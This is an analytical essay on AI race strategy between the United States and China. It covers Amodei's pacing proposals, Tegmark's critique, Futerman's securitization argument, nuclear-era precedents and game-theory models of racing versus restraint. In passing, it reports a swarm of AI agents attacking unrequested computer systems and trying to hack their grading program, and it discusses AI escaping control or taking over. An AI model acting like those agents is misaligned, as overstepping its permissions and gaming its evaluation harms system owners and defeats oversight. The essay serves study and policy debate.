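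Delaney's review shows why people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to threaten sabotage. Someone who thinks AI will probably remain controllable, and who fears nuclear war most, should prefer that nobody threaten to attack data centres. Someone who thinks superintelligence built in a hurry would almost certainly escape control may accept a considerable risk of war to slow it down. Delaney adds a third consideration, which is how much better or worse the future would be if China shared in running it. Neither the critics nor Hendrycks and Khoja can settle that question by refining the escalation ladder.

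## Keeping an allied lead and spending it on safety

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China without putting the labs under government command or threatening anyone's data centres. They would do this mainly by refusing to sell China advanced chips, and would use the time gained to build AI more carefully. His plan is milder than Aschenbrenner's Project or MAIM, but it makes AI safer only if whoever is ahead agrees to slow down.

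### A coalition of democracies

Amodei set out the strategy, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage in his reply that month, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. Even a temporary advantage would give the coalition military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The remaining adversaries would eventually do better by taking the same deal than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have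 won.

Amodei gives fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre around 2027. If one country's military owned this "country of geniuses", he doubts any other country could defend itself. He shares Aschenbrenner's doubt that nuclear weapons would be enough, and adds that AI could take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without presenting a clear moment for a nuclear response. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI capabilities with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

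He prefers chips as the point of control because China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive before China catches up. He compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

The labs would remain private, under a common legal framework that restrained the race between them. Amodei also wants limits on democratic governments, which could turn AI on their own citizens. He argues that they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda, and he wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later came into dispute with the Pentagon over limits of this kind. Amodei also lists AI companies among the dangers, and admits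 that this is awkward for the chief executive of one.

### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark objects that the coalition could lose everything even if it won the race, because nobody would be able to control what it had built. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks Amodei's "eternal 1991" would more likely be an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

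His evidence was the state of alignment research in 2024. Most of it trained language models not to say harmful things, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids barely existed. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because a company that might lose the race would want its competitors to keep control of their AGI and so would publish its plan.

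Amodei agrees with Tegmark that AI could escape human control, perhaps catastrophically, but disagrees about the odds. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls misalignment a real risk but denies that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. Tegmark's conclusion follows if loss of control is nearly certain, since a lead would then be worthless. But if the leader has a good chance of keeping control of the AI, who leads matters a great deal, especially to someone who fears permanent dictatorship about as much as extinction.

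Tegmark proposed that countries build only "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. A developer could release AGI only after showing quantitatively that it was safe enough, just as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. Once the United States and China had both set such standards, they could harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. Tegmark thought tools could deliver nearly all the benefits people wanted from AI, and that AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

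Tegmark's proposal to build tools instead of AGI is a good answer to people who want AGI soon for medicine or economic growth. It is a weaker answer to people who fear a Chinese victory, because it relies on China's leaders seeing uncontrolled AGI as a danger to themselves. It has also become harder to apply since 2024, because companies now use general-purpose agents for much of the work that Tegmark assigned to tools, and a regulator would have to decide which systems still count as tools.

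The quoted passage from *Machines of Loving Grace* left Amodei open to this criticism because it explains how a lead would help democracy but not how it would help anyone control AI. He explained the latter in 2026.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies held back, autocracies would carry on. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, made possible by denying autocracies foreign chips. They would then take a few years longer to reach powerful AI, and democracies could "spend" part of that buffer on working more carefully while still winning comfortably. He added in a footnote that the buffer could not exceed a few years, because China would eventually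 make its own chips. His argument is close to Aschenbrenner's case for a margin, but relies on export controls instead of a national project.

By September, Amodei wanted more than moderation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

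He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, as METR's now do at Anthropic.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In January he had been sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except on bioweapons, so the third step is a real change. He warned, however, that some steps might be much harder than others.

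In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his September essay appeared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

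Amodei does not think he was wrong to oppose a pause in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He still opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports. Amodei still thinks democracies need a lead, but he has changed his mind about how much of it to spend on safety.

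### Whether the lead is long enough

In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. In November, he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, the United States could use up its entire lead and still have less time than he wants.

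Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead. Amodei complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals, so the small current lead does not prove that stricter controls would fail. But controls work slowly, and if AI is already speeding up its own development, a longer lead may come too late. The other way to gain time is for China to slow down too.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly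 as possible without losing. This last resort is close to Amodei's preferred plan.

The choice between them depends on how long it takes to learn to control superintelligence. A lead might be enough if this takes several months, but no lead anyone has described would be enough if it takes five years. Forethought's political doubt about Aschenbrenner's margin, which Gideon Futerman has pressed further, also applies to this lead.

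### Anthropic's six weeks

The best recent evidence that a leader will spend time on safety comes from a company. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic needed time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so its new shareholders learned early that it would put safety work ahead of its schedule.

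Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raised a similar suspicion about an earlier appeal, noting that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its June call for labs worldwide to slow down or pause.

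Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much later a given level of capability arrives when a company adopts some restriction. Much about this process is uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and the project reports the middle one.

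Six weeks shrink to a few days because Anthropic delayed a training run and did not stop its research. Its staff and its existing models can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. What the company loses is mainly the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the weeks before it arrives. As a rough illustration, which is much simpler than the project's model, suppose this help would have made research 6 per cent faster. The loss is then

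42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because the delays add up. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for each model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and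 a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using an earlier model that was only slightly worse. Even the longer wait would gain much less than a year or two.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day offer, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

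The estimate of two to three days is weak evidence of whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic wanted protections in place before the weights existed, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. The estimate depends on how much AI progress comes from new pretraining and how much from other research. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It could be lower still than the true delay if pretraining matters more than the model assumes, and a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, showed pretraining improving much faster over the past year or so. But the true delay would have to be many times longer to make much difference to a plan that needs a year.

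The episode also doesn't show that a country would spend its lead on safety. When Anthropic waits, it loses some ground to OpenAI and Google, but because they can continue, the United States loses little of its lead over China. A president who delayed every American lab would be taking a much bigger risk.

Anthropic also has its own reason not to fall too far behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says the company improves the industry through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because recruits and customers like them. He admits that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and the other to better safety practices.

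Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, defends the company with some rough odds. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. I agree, but if a slowdown by everyone raised the chance to 90 per cent, it would be better than either outcome, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to seek a common limit even while it was right to continue.

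Pachocki has proposed that developers promise not to push pretraining past an agreed point until they can understand and monitor their models better. They would measure that point partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but consider it weaker than other proposals, partly because a company could build an extremely capable model that had high perplexity. A promise among American companies would also leave China free to catch up.

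## The argument that national framing defeats the protection of humanity

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect that a country racing China could still slow down when safety required it. In July 2024 Gideon Futerman argued that it could not, because a government that thinks its survival depends on winning will keep going, and so will its rivals. He based this argument on a theory from the dissertation of Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist.

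### Sears's theory

Sears asked why states so rarely do enough about dangers that could end civilisation, and called this macrosecuritization failure. *Against Aschenbrenner* quotes his definition, which covers only cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard has raised the alarm and proposed extraordinary action.

He first explains that without a world government, nobody can act for humanity as a cabinet acts for a country, so the great powers have to agree. In a related paper he defined a great power as a state able to threaten humanity's existence, so he counted only the United States, Russia and China.

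National securitization, which casts a rival state as the threat, competes for these governments' attention with humanity macrosecuritization, which casts the danger itself as the threat. According to the dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, three conditions influence which framing prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- what powerful domestic groups want, and how much influence they have over the government
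- what political leaders believe about the threat

When these conditions favour the national framing, leaders fear the rival more than the danger itself, and the attempt to protect humanity fails.

Futerman lists ten cases that Sears considered: international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. He counts proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter as at least partial successes. Sears studied three cases at length: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He applied the theory to AI more than a year before Aschenbrenner published his essays.

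### Atomic energy and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many Americans expected the next major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how this fear led serious officials to propose schemes more intrusive than anything in the United Nations charter. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. By March 1946 a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted a detailed plan for an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal.

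Oppenheimer's group thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would keep their power stations and fuel them with material that the group wrongly believed it could make useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages but keep making them until the authority existed.

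President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and made it more hawkish. He left mining to private companies, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

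Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. Only the United States had any bombs. Each side was asking the other to take the big risk first, and both soon valued the talks mainly as propaganda. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

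Much of this fits Sears's theory. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress that if atomic weapons were to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". He controlled the secret information about the bomb and used it to convince Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Groves usually predicted 20 years, but it lasted four. In early 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring reduced public support for international control. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

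However, Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any plan that proceeds in stages gives one side an advantage at each stage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer, better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. The episode therefore cannot show that national framing caused the failure, because distrust between the two governments could have caused both.

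### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the gases and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out and helped poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the UN has ratified the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

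The Montreal Protocol also fits the theory. Scientists spoke with authority, both superpowers joined, and people saw chlorofluorocarbons, rather than a foreign country, as the threat. But no army needed these gases, so a country that gave them up was no easier to attack. Chemical companies could make substitutes. The American government had also calculated that preventing skin cancer among its own citizens was worth far more than the cost of the cuts.

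The national framing hardly had a chance to compete in the ozone case, so its defeat there is weak evidence about AI, which governments do want for their armies. It is also doubtful that anyone securitized the ozone hole in the Copenhagen School's sense, since governments dealt with it through ordinary diplomacy and trade rules. That ordinary approach may be the more useful precedent, because it suggests that a danger to everyone doesn't always need emergency politics.

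### Futerman's argument

Futerman's case against *Situational Awareness* runs roughly as follows:

1. People decide what counts as a security matter, and influential speakers help them decide.
2. The national and humanity framings compete, because they protect different things by different means.
3. When great powers adopt the national framing, they usually fail to remove threats to humanity.
4. In the case of AGI, the national framing would close off the safest options, including a pause and a joint international project.
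5. A lead won through national securitization cannot be spent on safety unless someone first undoes the securitization.
6. Expert communities help determine which framing prevails, and AI safety researchers are such a community.
7. Aschenbrenner's essays therefore make catastrophe more likely, and AI safety researchers should oppose the framing.

The first premise is the central claim of securitization theory. Futerman concludes from it that Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the government takeover he claims only to predict.

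Futerman grants that Aschenbrenner is not simply a nationalist and probably believes that protecting the free world protects everyone. But Futerman thinks this makes little practical difference, because the officials Aschenbrenner hopes to influence care mainly about the nation. Clare, a commenter, replied that Aschenbrenner values American leadership as a way to keep many ways of life possible. Futerman answered that national securitization would have the same effects whatever its advocate's motives.

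The fourth premise is about what a government stops considering. Once officials believe that AI supremacy is essential to survival, Futerman argues, they will race even without a serious competitor. A moratorium then looks like surrender, and a joint project looks like helping the enemy. Even the safety policies that AI companies already follow may seem a distraction. Another commenter, Charlie Harrison, compared this to the securitization of the internet after the September 2001 attacks. He thinks it impeded privacy regulation in the United States.

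The fifth premise is the most important for Aschenbrenner's plan. He has to persuade the government that being first matters more than almost anything else in order to get the Project, and then somebody has to persuade the same government that it can delay being first and use its lead for safety. Futerman adds that security establishments have often believed they were in races that were over or had never begun.

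Amodei is a partial counterexample, since he came to favour slowing down while still wanting democracies to lead, but he has not had to persuade a defence ministry. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a closer precedent. The United States offered to give it up only on terms that kept it ahead until the last stage. This is one case, and the rival had good reason to be suspicious, but it went as Futerman would predict.

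Futerman hoped that AI researchers would do better than the atomic scientists, who organised only after the bomb existed, by which time they were losing influence. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the scientists spent much of their energy in 1946 on a law about who would control atomic energy within the United States. Futerman wrote that AI safety, by contrast, had plenty of money, and that people connected with it held influential positions in and around government. Futerman also argued that AI companies would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies had with climate change, because they had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, and that a moratorium on AGI would disrupt far fewer lives than an emergency programme to end fossil fuel use.

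AI safety researchers have taken different positions since then. Hendrycks co-wrote a national-security strategy, while many employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 appeal for an international effort. Experts may still influence the framing, but this split makes it much less likely that they will settle it together.

### Whether the cases support the theory

Futerman wrote that the dominance of national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. A reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. Under Sears's definition, an attempt counts as a failure only if states do too little, so the definition does include the bad outcome. Futerman admitted that he had put the point badly. He also called the definition slippery, because states might remove a danger without accepting that it threatened humanity.

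The concession does not refute the causal claim. Someone could still show that national framing makes states do too little, but they would have to classify the framing without looking at the result. Nuclear non-proliferation shows how hard this is. Futerman counts it as a partial success for the humanity framing. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had selfish reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own. A scholar could just as well count non-proliferation as a success for the national framing.

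Sears's own three conditions raise a further difficulty. If the balance of power and the interests of domestic groups largely determine which framing prevails, an essay like Aschenbrenner's may be more a result of the rivalry than a cause of it. Harrison similarly suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric. Futerman's argument depends mainly on leaders' beliefs, the condition most open to persuasion.

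There are also only ten cases. Sears examined just three in detail, and AI does not yet have an outcome. Readers objected that AI is too unusual for such comparisons. Futerman replied that history is a limited but useful guide, that he cites Sears so heavily because he finds the case studies convincing, and that Aschenbrenner relies on history too. The reply is fair as an answer to Aschenbrenner, whose favourite precedent is a single project, but the sample is still small.

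A simpler explanation, that great powers protect humanity when it requires little sacrifice, fits most of the ten cases about as well. They could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Non-proliferation mostly restrained other countries. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them, partly because it had little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built a huge programme. Giving up nuclear weapons or fossil fuels would have been a far greater sacrifice. The loss of biodiversity is also hard to blame mainly on fear of a foreign rival.

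In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) start from the same failures but put less weight on rivalry. They compare the atomic talks of the 1940s with the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that history will go on indefinitely. A warning that humanity may run out of time therefore challenges the system itself, and policymakers respond by treating the danger as something the world can live with forever. If this argument is right, a government could ignore a threat to humanity even without an enemy.

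*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears, emphasises timing. Its author explains in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that people disagreed in 1945 about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded that international control was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defences around the bomb, and eliminating it had become difficult and costly. Nuclear deterrence also seemed to make major wars rarer, so each generation had a reason to keep it and leave most of the risk to the next.

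The article suggests that AI might follow the same path, which complicates Futerman's argument that an AI treaty should be easier than the Baruch Plan. He reasons that no country would have to surrender superintelligence, because it does not exist yet. That is an advantage, but leaders also have the least evidence of a danger before the technology exists, and may not be willing to give up much to prevent it.

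### Whether the humanity framing was within reach

Stephen Clare mainly objected that *Against Aschenbrenner* treats a problem of incentives as a choice between stories. Aschenbrenner had argued that any treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. A more inspiring account of humanity's common interest would not remove that incentive.

Futerman admitted that he had missed this passage, but replied that Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on a particular theory of how states behave. Under *defensive realism*, in which states mainly seek enough power to be safe, a treaty could last. Neither side can be sure of winning the race, and a country about to win might provoke a war. Both might therefore prefer a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence, backed by mutual monitoring and the threat of force. Futerman also noted that the Cold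 War had often restrained smaller rivalries, and hoped that a shared fear of AI could restrain the rivalry between the United States and China.

He thought there was time for this because governments had devised and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, but that plan failed, so its speed offers little reassurance. He also suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only a government in a state of emergency would pay for it, so avoiding the Project could delay AGI considerably. That argument is much weaker now because private investors have since put up money on the scale of the American defence budget.

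Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation. But he wanted Futerman to show that national securitization is worse on balance than attempting cooperation, given that the attempt might fail and could then allow dangerous AI to spread or an authoritarian government to entrench itself. The essay does not show this. Futerman conceded that his argument would not convince someone who thinks cooperation is very difficult, alignment is fairly easy, and an American lead is the best way to protect freedom. Seth Herd, another reader, agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives, but still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about what to do.

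A reader who expected Donald Trump to win the 2024 election raised a more practical objection. The reader thought that Trump's running mate, JD Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, and that national-security officials might be the only people who could change Republicans' minds. The reader wanted to talk to these officials and was not asking for a Manhattan Project, but expected that talking to them would more or less inevitably lead to one.

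Futerman shared the pessimism about a second Trump administration but disagreed with the conclusion. He said a national framing was among the worst alternatives even if a humanity framing was unattainable. He argued that it could undermine technical standards, safety tests and legal duties that require no emergency, and that Republicans care about things other than national security.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that support from officials who think mainly about power and national interest can be crucial to any scheme of international control. Such officials sometimes change their minds. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, was hawkish about the bomb until he found that it did not help him bargain with the Soviets, and he then adopted a more cooperative plan. Their support is also fickle, and Truman lost interest in international control within months. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials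 who are about to leave office, and give the example of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who urged an atomic agreement with Moscow just before he retired in September 1945.

So advocates may well need the security establishment, but they can brief officials on the danger of losing control of AI without telling them that America must build it first. Futerman's objection applies to the second message. It is harder to know whether officials who heard only the warning would decide on their own that America must build AI first.

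### Restraint out of national interest

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements in Moscow that limited their missiles and missile defences. *The Baruch Plan*, a study published for Congress soon afterwards, presented the plan's failure in 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. Each government still regarded the other as its main enemy, but accepted limits because it thought they would benefit its own country. This shows that national framing does not always prevent restraint.

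But the agreements left both countries able to destroy each other, and the number of warheads kept growing. This was still a failure by Sears's standard, which is whether states did enough to remove the danger. The timing also supports Futerman's worry about spending a lead, because the United States accepted these limits after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. It had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, while it was well ahead in warheads, but that treaty moved testing underground and did not stop the arms race.

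Nuclear weapons may also be easier to limit than AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty for a similar reason. If this argument is right, the self-interest that led to the Moscow agreements would not lead to an AI agreement unless governments had another reason to stop.

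Loss of control could be that reason, since an AI that escaped control would threaten the country that built it along with everyone else. Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones argues that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own national security. Hatz similarly finds that much of the strategic literature comparing AI with nuclear weapons treats states' interests as something governance must address.

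A government's decision to race or to try to stop AGI therefore depends more on what it fears, and less on what it wants to protect, than Futerman's argument suggests. A president who cares only about Americans still has good reason to want superintelligence stopped everywhere if they believe no one could control it, while one who mainly fears China has reason to race. Futerman partly allows for this when he writes that national securitization will speed up AI unless people see AGI itself as the threat. Under that exception, AI safety researchers would have to convince presidents that superintelligence is dangerous to the country that builds it, which is a more modest task than persuading them to put humanity before their country. That task will be harder if other advisers have already told them that losing the race is the greater danger.

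## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Futerman's critics had told him that the race to AGI was a problem of incentives, which a better story about humanity would not solve. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published in December 2024, five months after *Against Aschenbrenner*, addresses those incentives. It argues that racing to superintelligence works against a nation's own survival, even for the country that gets there first.

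### How the case for racing turns on itself

Katzke and Futerman grant, without defending them, two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and want above all to survive.

The advantage can be decisive only if it arrives suddenly. If AI strengthened armed forces gradually, rivals could keep up through projects of their own, or see defeat coming and interfere. The advantage also has to overcome rivals' nuclear weapons. A country racing for it has to get past three dangers in turn.

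It first has to avoid a war. The reasoning is the same as behind MAIM: China might prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories to permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and they find a problem with each:

- **China has not noticed what superintelligence could do.** Then China is not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
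- **The United States hides its project.** A project of that size would show up in its power use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
- **China thinks it may win.** Then the race is so close that the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Good security does not help much, because China can keep up easily if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. The war game is weak evidence, and Burdette and Demelash later estimated that the absolute probability of a preventive war is low.

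The country then has to control the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes failure both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI that could overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it. A sudden advantage also implies very fast progress, probably by AI that improves AI, and methods that controlled one model may not work on a far more capable one a few months later.

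Finally, the race serves its purpose only if American democracy survives winning it. Whoever controls a system stronger than the armed forces of the great powers also has more force than the American courts, police and army combined. Katzke and Futerman would want the system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a secret crash project would leave time to work out how to make it do so.

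If the United States had a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding all three would be 0.7³, or about one in three.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, cites the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent. The monopoly gave the United States enormous influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Supporters of racing can answer that the United States survived, outlasted the Soviet Union, and would have been worse off under a Soviet monopoly. They can likewise argue that a one-in-three chance of success is enough to justify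 racing to superintelligence unless holding back offers better prospects.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which holding back is the worse choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk. But its choice depends on what it expects China to do, and it would hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

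A small table shows how. The numbers are what one country gains from each outcome, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the country should hold back too when

4p + 1(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means when p is at least one half. This is a trust dilemma. Joint restraint is stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. A race is stable too, because neither gains by stopping alone. The countries would both prefer restraint, so what they need is enough confidence in each other.

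Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint only 3. Racing then has an expected payoff of 4p + 2(1 − p) and holding back has one of 3p + 1(1 − p), so racing is better by 1 whatever the probability p that the other country holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing even if it fully trusts the other to hold back. An agreement would have to punish cheating heavily enough to make holding back the better choice.

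The two games differ only in whether a country would rather race alone or have nobody race. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to prefer that nobody race, because even a country racing alone could provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

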